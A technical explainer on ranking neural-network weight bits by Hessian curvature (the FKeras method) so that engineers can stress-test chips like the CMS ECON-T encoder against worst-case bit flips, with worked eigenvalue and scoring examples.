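# Ranking neural-network weight bits by Hessian sensitivity and flipping the top-ranked bits as a worst-case reliability test

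## Bit flips in stored weights and the worst-case question

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function gives useful outputs. A computer stores each weight as a short string of bits. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and from then on the network computes with the altered weight. Engineers who put networks into vehicles, medical devices or particle detectors need to know how much harm such flips can do.

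Only a few bit flips do much harm, and they are hard to find without testing every bit. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) measures how sharply the network's error curves upward as its weights change, uses this to score each weight, and ranks the bits from most to least dangerous. An engineer can then flip the top k bits together and treat the result as an estimate of the worst damage k flips could do.

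### How a chip stores a weight

Small networks on specialised chips often use signed fixed-point numbers. Every bit position has a fixed place value, and the weight is the sum of the place values where the bit is 1. In two's complement, the standard signed version, the first place value is negative. Take a 4-bit weight with place values −1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The string 0101 stands for 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, and 1110 stands for −1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = −0.25. Flipping each bit of these two weights in turn gives:

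| Place value of the flipped bit | 0101 (0.625) becomes | Change | 1110 (−0.25) becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1101 = −0.375 | −1 | 0110 = 0.75 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 0001 = 0.125 | −0.5 | 1010 = −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0111 = 0.875 | +0.25 | 1100 = −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1/8 | 0100 = 0.5 | −0.125 | 1111 = −0.125 | +0.125 |

The direction of the change depends on whether the bit held a 0 or a 1, but its size depends only on the bit's position, so flipping the bit at a given position changes any weight in the network by the same amount. The most significant bit (MSB), which in this format is also the sign bit, has the largest effect, and the least significant bit (LSB) has the smallest. The network that Weng and colleagues studied most closely has 6-bit weights with a sign bit, one integer bit and four fraction bits. Its place values are −2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so no single flip can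 change a weight by more than 2.

Bit flips have very different effects in float32, the 32-bit floating-point format common on larger computers. It works like scientific notation, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a power of two, and 23 mantissa bits that hold the digits. For a weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the value to 1, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2^128 to about 1.7 × 10^38, and flipping the last mantissa bit changes it by about one part in eight million. *SENTRY* (Bhaduri, Taheri and colleagues, 2026), a study of bit flips in image-classifying networks, reports that exponent flips also often produce "not a number" values, which then spread through the rest of the calculation.

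In float32, then, a bit's position largely indicates how much flipping it matters, and Weng and colleagues point out that some earlier methods saved time by testing only the eight exponent bits. A 6-bit fixed-point network has no exponent bits, so that shortcut isn't available. Position still matters there, but the network has thousands of sign bits, and flipping any of them changes its weight by the same magnitude. Finding the sign bits that matter therefore requires a criterion other than position.

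### Slope and curvature of the loss

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and training tries to lower it. Each possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. Training moves downhill and stops near the bottom of a valley. A bit flip suddenly moves the weights to another point on the map, and the damage is measured by how much higher the loss is there.

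The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Near a minimum, these slopes are all close to zero, so the gradient is a poor guide to how much changing a weight affects the loss. How quickly the slopes change matters more, and this is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. A network with n weights has an n × n Hessian, so 2,120 weights give about 4.5 million entries.

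Most of the useful information in the Hessian is in a few directions. Suppose the loss valley is shaped like a canoe. The loss rises quickly with a step across the canoe but stays almost level with a step along it. These two directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature in that direction. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together form an eigenpair. The top eigenpairs are those with the largest eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors give the directions in which the loss rises most steeply.

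An eigenvector usually mixes many weights, so the effect of one flip can depend on which others occur with it. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and a loss of 2(a + b)² + 0.01(a − b)², and has been trained to the minimum at a = b = 0. The loss rises most steeply when both weights change equally in the same direction (eigenvalue 8) and least steeply when they change equally in opposite directions (eigenvalue 0.04). A flip that raises a alone by 1/2 increases the loss by about 0.5. If a second flip raises b by 1/2, the total increase is 2. If it instead lowers b by 1/2, the total increase is only 0.01, because the second flip offsets almost all of the first one's effect on the loss.

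For any network the same reasoning takes the form

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where θ is the list of trained weights, δ the change that the flips make to them, L the loss, g the gradient and H the Hessian. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds about λs²/2, once the gradient is close to zero. The approximation is reliable only for small steps. A sign-bit flip in the 6-bit format is not a small step: it moves the weight by 2, about half the width of the whole range that the format can represent. Curvature at the trained weights is thus a local measurement used to predict a jump that is anything but local, and whether it predicts well is something only experiments can settle.

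Some evidence suggests that the valley picture is fair for small quantised networks (those whose weights have only a few bits). *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024) plotted the loss around versions of the same particle-physics network trained at several bit widths. The surface was very jagged with 2-bit weights and relatively smooth with 4-bit and 6-bit weights, and the minimum became sharp and narrow with 8-bit weights. A follow-up, *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2025), turned this kind of inspection into a method and applied it to two sensing networks that must work under noise and perturbations.

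### Where flips come from, and fault models

Bhaduri and colleagues define a soft error as a transient fault that corrupts stored data without damaging the hardware. Ionising radiation and electromagnetic interference cause soft errors, most commonly single-event upsets, in which one bit in a memory cell or register flips. Failing memory and attackers who deliberately disturb memory can also corrupt bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) studies deliberate attacks and concentrates on sign bits, partly because hardware attacks can hit one bit position across many weights more consistently than arbitrary bits.

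Researchers study bit flips through fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose, usually in simulation, and measure how the output changes. They first state their assumptions about which bits can flip, how many and how often, which together are called a fault model. The single-bit model allows one flip at a time, so the experimenter restores each bit before flipping the next. The multi-bit model allows several flips at once, which is realistic when flips accumulate faster than the memory is rewritten.

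Many earlier studies looked for faults in a network's intermediate results rather than its weights. Weng and colleagues explain that large networks usually fetch their weights from separate memory, which researchers assumed was protected by error-correcting codes. Weight faults matter more when the whole network is on one small chip, because a flipped weight keeps corrupting outputs until somebody reloads it, while an intermediate result lasts a single clock cycle and can corrupt only one output. Weng and colleagues therefore restrict both of their fault models to the weights.

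### The ECON-T chip

Their main example comes from CMS, one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CMS is getting a new endcap calorimeter, an instrument that measures the energy of particles through more than six million channels. These produce far more data than the detector can send out, so a chip called ECON-T compresses it there. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (Lupi, Bergamin and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of ECON-T chips in the detector at more than twenty thousand and reports that the production design went to the manufacturer in December 2023.

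Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues (2021) designed the chip's neural network in *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression*. (An ASIC is a chip built for one job.) Every 25 nanoseconds, the network receives 336 bits of readings from 48 sensor cells and has to reduce them to between 48 and 144 bits. It is the first half of an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses data into a few numbers and a decoder network tries to rebuild the original from them. The encoder has one convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the sensor image, and one dense layer, which connects everything to 16 outputs. According to *Design and first test results of the CMS HGCAL ECON-T ASIC* (2022), the network is one of four compression algorithms that users of the chip can choose, so CMS does not depend on it alone.

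Di Guglielmo and colleagues judge the rebuilt image by its earth mover's distance (EMD) from the original. The EMD is the least total work, amount of energy times distance moved, needed to rearrange the energy in one image to match the other, so a perfect copy scores zero. Because the EMD is slow to compute and not differentiable, they train on a faster approximation to it. A Hessian needs a loss that can be differentiated twice, so they rank bits by the curvature of the approximation but measure the damage from flips with the EMD itself.

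The original design has 2,288 six-bit weights, or 13,728 bits. Weng and colleagues count 2,120 weights, or 12,720 bits, in the version they tested. Their count is 168 weights lower because their filters read one input array instead of three, which removes 144 weights, and because they leave out 24 bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs). The figures below use their count.

They expect about one flip every 15 seconds in each chip and say the operators reload the weights every four hours, which gives 960 expected flips between reloads. They also quote the rate as about 0.06 flips per second, which would give 864, so the figure is accurate to perhaps ten per cent. A weight corrupted just after a reload stays in use for up to 576 billion compressions. The 960 flips amount to 7.5% of all the weight bits. If they land at random, some bits get hit twice and return to their correct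 value, which leaves about 890 bits wrong at the end of the four hours.

The figure of 960 flipped bits assumes an unprotected chip. The ECON-T design stores its weights in triplicate and corrects a flipped copy by majority vote, so the real chip is not expected to hold 960 wrong bits. *LDMX* (2025), which describes a dark-matter experiment that also plans to use ECON-T, reports on tests of the manufactured chip and describes the expected impact of single-event effects in CMS as low. The 960 flips are best read as the number of errors the protection has to correct, and as a natural value of k for a stress test.

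### Average harm and worst harm

The standard way to estimate the effect of those flips is to draw them at random. Weng and colleagues flipped 960 randomly chosen bits, ran the damaged network on 20,000 validation inputs, and repeated the experiment 14,000 times. They chose 14,000 trials to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point at 98% confidence. Random sampling is practical even for large networks because the number of trials needed hardly depends on network size. Bhaduri and colleagues needed 16,538 trials for the same margin at 99% confidence on a network with 176 million weight bits. Testing each of those bits individually, at ten seconds per bit, would have taken 56 years.

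Random trials give good estimates of how often bit flips cause failures and how severe those failures are on average, but they are nearly useless for finding the worst case. If one flip pattern in a million is ruinous, 14,000 random patterns have about a 1.4% chance of including at least one, so an engineer who sees no ruinous failures learns very little about whether such patterns exist.

Measurements suggest that the worst bit flip can do much more damage than the average one. Bhaduri and colleagues found that only about 3% of single flips in their float32 networks caused a failure, but most of those failures were catastrophic. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes the same pattern for sign bits, where random flips usually have a negligible effect but one well-chosen flip can destroy a filter's ability to detect features. Two flips in the same filter may partly cancel,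 much as in the two-weight example, so the paper's attack spreads its flips over different filters.

Whether the average or the worst case matters depends on what causes the flips. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so the average is nearly irrelevant. Radiation flips bits at random, so the answer depends on the number of flips. If each of twenty thousand unprotected chips had 960 flips every four hours, each of the 12,720 weight bits would flip about 1,500 times across the detector in that period. The worst single bit would therefore flip constantly on one chip or another, but the worst set of 960 bits would practically never flip together by chance. For radiation, a worst-case test with large k gives a deliberately pessimistic bound, which is useful for deciding what to protect but misleading as a forecast.

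Finding the worst set by brute force is possible only when k is tiny. With 12,720 bits there are 12,720 single flips, and Weng and colleagues did test them all. The number of possible pairs is 12,720 × 12,719 / 2, or about 81 million. There are about 343 billion sets of three. At one second per test, the pairs would take two and a half years and the triples nearly 11,000 years. For k = 960 the count is

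$$\binom{12{,}720}{960} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{1476},$$

which puts exhaustive search out of the question on any computer.

Testing every bit alone and then flipping the k most harmful together would find the worst set of k bits if their harms simply added up, but flips can reinforce or cancel each other. Even the single-bit tests take too much computation for a network with hundreds of millions of weight bits. A ranking computed from curvature avoids the search and gives one set of k bits to flip. The damage from that set is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because another set of k bits may do more harm.

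## Computing the largest Hessian eigenvalues and their eigenvectors

The ranking needs the top few eigenpairs of the Hessian. For a network as small as ECON-T's, we can write out the whole matrix and run a standard eigenvalue routine. The 4.5 million entries fill about 18 megabytes in float32, and the routine needs on the order of n³ operations, here about ten billion, which a laptop finishes in seconds. This method is impractical for larger networks. Bhaduri and colleagues sampled a network with 176 million weight bits, or 5.5 million float32 weights, whose Hessian would fill about 120 terabytes.

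Iterative methods avoid the problem because they require only a way to multiply the Hessian by a vector, not access to the matrix itself.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

Let g be the gradient of the loss and v any fixed vector with one entry per weight. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,(g^{\top} v) = Hv.$$

The identity holds because v doesn't depend on the weights, so differentiating the product only differentiates g, whose derivative is H. In practice, we first compute g with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. We then take the dot product of g and v, a single number that still depends on the weights, and backpropagate through it to get Hv.

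A toy loss with three weights makes this concrete. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the distances of the weights from their trained values, and let

$$L = 2d_1^2 + 2d_1d_2 + 2d_2^2 + 0.4\,d_3^2, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient is (4d₁ + 2d₂, 2d₁ + 4d₂, 0.8d₃). For v = (1, 0, 0) the dot product is 4d₁ + 2d₂, whose gradient is (4, 2, 0), the first column of H. The matrix has three eigenpairs:

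| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | the first two move together |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 | the first two move in opposite directions |
| 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) | only the third moves |

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, say that a Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as one gradient backpropagation. A fuller count in the PyTorch forum discussion *Efficient O(N) Hessian Vector Product with Pearlmutter trick* gives one unit of compute for the forward pass, one for the first backward pass and two for the second. The total is four units, compared with two for an ordinary gradient. Mixing forward and backward differentiation reduces it to three. Either way, the compute is a small multiple of that for a gradient, in line with the theory that Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) set out to test in practice in *How to compute Hessian-vector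 products?*

### Power iteration

Multiplying a vector by H stretches it most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration repeats the multiplication until that direction dominates:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Record v·Hv as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
4. Replace v with Hv, scaled back to length 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing by more than a set tolerance.

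Starting the toy loss from (1, 0, 0) instead of a random vector gives:

| Product | v | Hv | Estimate v·Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447, 0) | (4.472, 3.578, 0) | 5.6 |
| 3 | (0.781, 0.625, 0) | (4.373, 4.061, 0) | 5.95 |
| 4 | (0.733, 0.680, 0) | (4.292, 4.187, 0) | 5.99 |
| 5 | (0.716, 0.698, 0) | (4.260, 4.225, 0) | 5.999 |

The estimates approach the largest eigenvalue, 6, and the vector approaches its eigenvector, (0.707, 0.707, 0). The starting vector is an equal mix of the first two eigenvectors. Each product multiplies the first eigenvector's part by 6 and the second's by 2, so the second part shrinks threefold relative to the first. In general, each product multiplies the second part's relative size by the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first.

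The method normally starts from a random vector because such a vector almost surely has a component along every eigenvector. The starting vector in this example, (1, 0, 0), has no component along the third weight, so the method would never find the eigenvalue 0.8, however many products it computed. Starting at (0, 0, 1) would be worse, because the method would return 0.8 as the largest eigenvalue and stop.

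The eigenvalue converges faster than the eigenvector, which matters because the ranking depends mostly on the eigenvector. In the toy loss, each product reduces the error in the eigenvalue about ninefold but the unwanted part of the vector only threefold. When the estimate reaches 5.95, it is within 1% of the true eigenvalue, but the vector is still about 6 degrees off.

The loop in *hessian.py*, the main file of Yao and Gholami's PyHessian library, checks only the eigenvalue for convergence. It stops when two successive estimates differ by less than 0.1%, or after 100 products. On the toy loss, it stops at the fifth product and returns the vector (0.710, 0.704, 0), which is accurate enough. If the estimates haven't converged after 100 products, the code returns the current vector without a warning.

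### Deflation for the next eigenpairs

The eigenvectors of a Hessian are perpendicular to each other, so the program can find the second one by running power iteration again while keeping v perpendicular to the first. In this method, called deflation, before each product the program subtracts from v its component along every eigenvector found so far, then rescales v.

For the toy loss, the second run can start from (1, 0, 1). Subtracting its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). The successive eigenvalue estimates are then 1.2, 1.71, 1.94 and 1.99, tending to 2. A third run, kept perpendicular to both known eigenvectors, can only find (0, 0, 1).

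In exact arithmetic, one subtraction at the start would be enough. On a computer, rounding errors reintroduce a small component along the first eigenvector, and each product in the toy example would triple that component relative to the one along the second. Yao and Gholami therefore repeat the subtraction at every step. Errors can still accumulate from one eigenpair to the next, because if the first eigenvector is slightly wrong, the second run removes a slightly wrong direction.

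### What "linear time" leaves out

Weng and colleagues say that extracting eigenpairs takes memory and time proportional to n, the number of weights. The memory claim is largely accurate, because the program stores r vectors of n numbers, plus the intermediate values that backpropagation needs for the current batch of inputs.

The time claim describes a single product for a fixed amount of data. The full job takes roughly

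$$4 \times N \times T \times r$$

forward passes, where N is the number of inputs, T the number of products per eigenpair and r the number of eigenpairs. Suppose an engineer wants ten eigenpairs of the ECON-T network from 20,000 inputs and every run goes to the 100-product limit. That costs 80 million forward passes. Testing all 12,720 bits one at a time on the same inputs costs 254 million, so in this bad case the shortcut saves only a factor of three.

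The computation saved grows with the size of the network. Weng and colleagues also tested an image classifier with 459,520 weight bits on 8,313 images. Testing it exhaustively takes 3.8 billion forward passes, more than a hundred times the computation needed for ten eigenpairs under the same assumptions. Estimating the Hessian from fewer inputs takes even less computation but may be less accurate.

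### Close eigenvalues and the Lanczos method

Power iteration converges much more slowly when the largest eigenvalues are close together. *Eigenvalues*, a worked example from another PyTorch library, curvlinops, uses a tiny untrained network whose top three eigenvalues are 1.494, 1.428 and 1.411. Separating the first eigenvector from the second takes about 51 matrix-vector products per decimal digit of accuracy, and separating the second from the third takes about 189. The toy loss needs about two products per digit for its first eigenvector.

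In the example, PyHessian's routine ran on this network with a tolerance ten times stricter than the default. It stopped after 72 Hessian-vector products for all three eigenpairs, an average of 24 each. After 24 products, the second eigenvector's share relative to the first falls only to about a third of its starting value. The computed vectors were therefore probably still mixtures of the true eigenvectors, even though the eigenvalues were within 2% of the exact ones.

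The length of the residual Hv − λv is a better convergence check than the change in the eigenvalue, and computing it takes one extra Hessian-vector product. The residual is zero for a true eigenpair. The error in the eigenvector is roughly the residual's length divided by the gap between λ and the nearest other eigenvalue, so the eigenvector can be inaccurate despite a small residual if the gap is narrow.

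The usual alternative to power iteration is the Lanczos method, which uses all the vectors v, Hv, H(Hv) and so on, rather than only the latest. It builds a set of perpendicular directions from them, works out how H acts within their span, and solves the resulting small eigenvalue problem exactly. On the toy loss, starting from (1, 0, 0), the first two directions already span the plane of the first two weights, so Lanczos finds the eigenvalues 6 and 2 exactly after two Hessian-vector products. It would miss 0.8 for the same reason that power iteration does.

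On the tiny network, SciPy's Lanczos routine, *eigsh*, needed 21 Hessian-vector products, compared with 72 for power iteration, and was more accurate. The curvlinops library recommends *eigsh*, while the hessian-eigenthings library offers both Lanczos and power iteration. For ranking bits, power iteration seems to have little advantage beyond its simplicity.

### Which loss to differentiate

The ECON-T ranking uses the curvature of the training loss, a physics-inspired relative of the mean squared error that Baldi and colleagues call "telescoping MSE". The ranking is useful only if weight changes that raise this loss also raise the EMD.

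That isn't guaranteed, because plain mean squared error gives the same penalty whether a unit of energy lands in the next cell or at the far edge of the sensor, while the EMD grows with the distance. A loss designed to imitate the EMD should reduce this difference, but an engineer can also check with little compute by flipping a few hundred random bits and seeing whether the two measures rank them similarly.

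Baldi and colleagues mention a differentiable version of the EMD but didn't test it. If it were used only for the Hessian, training would still leave the weights near a minimum of the training loss, not of the EMD. The slope of the EMD there may be well above zero, in which case curvature alone would miss part of the damage. Training on the differentiable version as well would avoid this.

### How to differentiate through rounding

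Programs that train quantised networks normally keep a precise copy of each weight and round it to the nearest storable value whenever they run the network. Rounding is a step function, so its exact derivative is zero except at the jumps. The exact gradient and Hessian with respect to the precise weights are therefore zero almost everywhere, and so are the Hessian's eigenvalues.

The common workaround, the straight-through estimator, rounds on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. Applied twice, it gives the curvature of a smooth network at the rounded values. It is cleaner to load the rounded weights into an ordinary full-precision network and compute the Hessian there, which gives much the same result. This at least measures the curvature at the weights the chip will hold. Baldi and colleagues trained their networks with rounding, using the Brevitas library, but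 don't say how they differentiated through the rounding, so another group couldn't be sure of reproducing their eigenvectors.

The ECON-T encoder also uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, where automatic differentiation assigns no curvature. A sign-bit flip can push many values across the kink, and the computed Hessian does not include that effect.

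### Which data, and how much

The Hessian of the loss is an average over inputs, so it describes the network's sensitivity only on those inputs. These inputs should resemble the ones the device will process in use. It is also sensible to keep them separate from the inputs later used to measure the damage, since using the same inputs for both could make the ranking look better than it is. Computing the Hessian for an autoencoder requires no labels, because its target is its own input.

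The amount of data used varies widely. Yao and colleagues used 50,000 images to estimate the distribution of eigenvalues and 4,096 for plots of the loss surface, while PyHessian's example script defaults to 200. With one small batch, the library computes the gradient once and reuses it for every Hessian-vector product. With many batches, it recomputes the gradient for each batch and averages the products, weighted by batch size. This gives exact products with the Hessian of the whole set but takes much more computation.

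A small batch gives a noisy Hessian, and the noise again turns the eigenvectors more when their eigenvalues are closer together. Suppose the noise adds 0.02 to the entry that couples two eigenvectors. This turns them by about 0.3 degrees in the toy loss, where the top two eigenvalues are 6 and 2, but by about 33 degrees when the eigenvalues are 1.428 and 1.411.

Computing the eigenvectors on two separate batches and taking the dot product of each matching pair shows whether they are stable. A value near 1 or −1 means that the vector is stable (the sign doesn't matter, because v and −v are equally good eigenvectors). A value near 0 means that the vector depends on the batch, or that two eigenvectors with close eigenvalues swapped places. More data reduces the noise, but it can't separate eigenvalues that are truly close.

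### How many eigenpairs

PyHessian computes only one eigenpair by default, which is risky for ranking weights. In the toy loss, the first two eigenvectors both have a zero in the third place, so any score built from them is zero for the third weight. Yet moving that weight by 2, as a sign-bit flip does in ECON-T, raises the loss by 1.6. The third weight gets a nonzero score only when r = 3. Yao and colleagues make the related point that, in networks with millions of weights, the top eigenvalues may not represent the loss surface's overall behavior.

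There is no standard value for r, the number of eigenvectors used. Baldi and colleagues include r in their formula for the weight score but report no value for it. Two rules of thumb follow from the mathematics. One is to raise r until the order of the weights stops changing much. The other is to cut the list at a wide gap between eigenvalues, never within a cluster. The individual eigenvectors in a cluster are unreliable, but the subspace they span is much more stable, so including the whole cluster removes most of the arbitrariness.

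### Negative eigenvalues

At a true minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. A clearly negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards in some direction. Baldi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a saddle point, often the result of poor training conditions.

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in magnitude. With eigenvalues of 5 and −6 it returns −6 first, and the ranking would then give most weight to a direction in which small changes lower the loss. A tie in magnitude is worse, because the program can stop at a value that isn't an eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 6 and −6 and the starting vector has components 0.8 and 0.6 along their eigenvectors, the first estimate is 1.68. The next product only reverses the sign of one component, so the second estimate is also 1.68, and the program stops because the estimate hasn't changed.

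Computing the most positive eigenvalues with *eigsh* avoids both errors, but it doesn't fix an undertrained network. Yao and colleagues tracked image classifiers through 180 passes over the training data and found that the range of eigenvalues changed greatly. Large negative eigenvalues are therefore a good reason to train for longer and recompute everything from the final weights.

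## Turning eigenvectors into a sensitivity score for each weight

To rank the weights, an engineer has to combine the r eigenvectors and their eigenvalues into one score per weight. The formula in FKeras is easy to compute, but it doesn't estimate the damage from a bit flip. Estimating that damage directly requires a different formula, which uses the same eigenpairs.

### The FKeras score

Weng and colleagues define the scores of all the weights together, as one vector:

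$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot \theta)\,v_i.$$

Here λᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th eigenvalue and eigenvector, and θ is the vector of trained weights. The dot product vᵢ·θ is the component of θ along vᵢ. For each of the r eigenpairs, the program multiplies vᵢ by this component and by λᵢ. It then adds the r resulting vectors, and entry j of the sum is the score of weight j.

Suppose the toy loss from the previous section has its minimum at the weights (0.5, −0.25, 0.75), and the chip stores them in the 4-bit format whose sign bit has place value −1. The score builds up as follows:

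| r | Eigenpair added | Its contribution | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0.75, 0.75, 0) | (0.75, 0.75, 0) |
| 2 | 2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (0.75, −0.75, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0.8, (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.6) | (1.5, 0, 0.6) |

Flipping a sign bit moves one weight by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the loss rises by 2 for the first weight, 2 for the second and 0.4 for the third. The scores from one eigenpair put the weights in the right order. Using all three eigenpairs makes the ranking worse, because the second weight then comes last even though flipping its sign bit raises the loss five times as much as flipping the third weight's.

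To see why, write the Hessian as a sum over its eigenpairs and keep only the first r terms. This gives the rank-r Hessian, and multiplying it by the weight vector gives exactly the FKeras score:

$$H_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i v_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad H_r\,\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i v_i\,(v_i^{\top}\theta) = s.$$

The Hessian times a vector is the rate at which the slopes change as the weights move along that vector. Moving along θ scales up every weight in proportion, so with all the eigenpairs included, the score of weight j is the rate at which its slope changes as the whole network is scaled up. In the toy example, scaling up the first weight contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to this rate for the second weight, and scaling up the second weight contributes 4 × (−0.25) = −1, so the total is zero. A flip in the second weight alone doesn't move the first weight, so there is no cancellation.

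Weng and colleagues describe the score as a way to find the weights that contribute most to the Hessian, but they don't derive it from the effect of flipping a bit.

With every eigenpair included, the score is Hθ, which takes one Hessian-vector product and no power iteration. Computing eigenvectors for this score is therefore useful only if keeping just r eigenpairs gives a better ranking than using all of them. An engineer can check for this benefit by computing Hθ as well and comparing the two rankings.

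### What one flip does to the loss

The second-order approximation of the loss becomes much simpler when only one bit flips. The change δ then has a single nonzero entry, a step of size Δ in weight j. Writing eⱼ for the vector with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere, we get

$$L(\theta + \Delta e_j) - L(\theta) \approx g_j\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{jj}\,\Delta^2.$$

The number Hⱼⱼ is the j-th entry on the Hessian's diagonal, the curvature of the loss when weight j moves alone. The off-diagonal entries drop out because each one multiplies the movements of two different weights. (They matter again when several bits flip together.)

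Near a minimum the slope gⱼ is small, so the curvature term is the main one left. In fixed-point storage, Δ² is the same for every weight at a given bit position, so sorting the weights by Hⱼⱼ also sorts them by estimated damage. For the toy loss, the diagonal is (4, 4, 0.8). Half of that is (2, 2, 0.4), which matches the true damage exactly because the loss is quadratic.

The eigenpairs give an approximation to the diagonal:

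$$H_{jj} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i\,v_{ij}^2,$$

where vᵢⱼ is entry j of eigenvector i. The toy values are (3, 3, 0) for r = 1, (4, 4, 0) for r = 2 and (4, 4, 0.8) for r = 3. Squaring the entries removes their signs, so as long as the eigenvalues are positive, no eigenpair can cancel another's contribution. The order can still shift as r grows, but each added eigenpair brings the estimate for every weight closer to the true diagonal or leaves it unchanged.

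The slope term exceeds the curvature term when |gⱼ| is larger than Hⱼⱼ|Δ|/2, so it isn't always negligible. For the ECON-T sign bit, which has a step of 2, |gⱼ| has to exceed Hⱼⱼ, but for the LSB, which has a step of 1/16, it only has to exceed Hⱼⱼ/32. A leftover slope too small to affect the order of the sign bits can therefore determine the order of the LSBs.

### When the FKeras score and the diagonal agree

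With only the top eigenvector (r = 1), the FKeras score and the diagonal estimate rank the weights in the same order, provided the engineer sorts by absolute value. The FKeras score of weight j is λ₁(v₁·θ)v₁ⱼ, and the diagonal estimate is λ₁v₁ⱼ². Both increase in magnitude with |v₁ⱼ|, and the other factors are the same for every weight. The rankings differ only if the weight vector θ is perpendicular to v₁, because every FKeras score is then zero.

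From r = 2 upwards, the FKeras score counts each eigenvector in proportion to how far the trained weights happen to extend along it. The damage from a flip doesn't depend on that. With the full Hessian, the score works out as

$$s_j = H_{jj}\,\theta_j + \sum_{k \neq j} H_{jk}\,\theta_k.$$

When the cross terms are small, the score ranks the weights in the same order as the Hessian diagonal if the weights are similar in size or if larger weights have larger curvatures. There is some evidence that larger weights do have larger curvatures. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale Using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez et al., 2025) found that the top eigenvectors overlap with the largest weights more than chance would predict. The overlap was stronger in larger networks, so it may be weak in a network with 2,120 weights.

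The FKeras score works poorly for weights equal to zero. Their own curvature contributes nothing to the score, yet flipping a sign bit changes them as much as it changes any other weight. Using the score on a pruned network, where many weights have been set to zero, therefore calls for caution.

If the weight vector behaved like a random vector unrelated to the Hessian, the typical size of weight j's FKeras score would be proportional to the length of row j of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A row with a large diagonal entry is always long. In the toy loss, the row lengths are 4.47, 4.47 and 0.8, which is the right order. Under that assumption, the FKeras score is a noisy version of a sensible ranking, with some weights misplaced because of cancellation. That may be why it works fairly well on real networks even though it measures something else.

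Weng and colleagues compare their score with random order, plain MSB-to-LSB order and the gradient, but not with the diagonal, so their results don't show which use of the eigenpairs is better.

### Signed or absolute scores

The FKeras score can be negative. If the toy loss has its minimum at (0.5, −0.5, 0.75) instead, the damage from each flip stays the same, but the scores for r = 3 become (1, −1, 0.6). Sorting them as signed numbers puts the second weight last again, but sorting by absolute value gives the right order.

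A score's sign has nothing to do with how dangerous a flip is. Negating an eigenvector doesn't change the score, since the eigenvector appears twice in the formula, but negating all the trained weights reverses the sign of every score. Sorting by signed score would put many sensitive weights at the end of the list just because their scores are negative.

Weng and colleagues write that a higher score means higher sensitivity, but neither their formula nor their description of the sort mentions an absolute value, so they may have sorted by signed value or by absolute value. Flipping the sign bits they ranked lowest mostly caused very little damage. A signed sort would have put large negative scores at the bottom, and some of those flips should have been harmful. The result therefore fits an absolute-value sort, but it would also fit a signed sort on a network with few large negative scores.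 Before relying on the ranking, a user should check the sorting step in their version of the code, and take absolute values if the code doesn't.

The Taylor estimate, by contrast, should keep its sign. A negative value means the loss is predicted to fall, so the flip should be harmless, and taking the absolute value would wrongly flag it as harmful.

### Computing the diagonal without eigenvectors

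FKeras already does nearly all the work needed for the diagonal. It estimates each layer's Hessian trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, with Hutchinson's method. The program draws a vector z whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, computes z·Hz, and averages over many draws. That dot product is a sum of one term per weight:

$$z_j (Hz)_j = H_{jj} + \sum_{k \neq j} H_{jk}\,z_j z_k.$$

The random signs make the second part average to zero, so each term averages to its own diagonal entry. The program can therefore get the whole diagonal by averaging the terms separately instead of adding them first.

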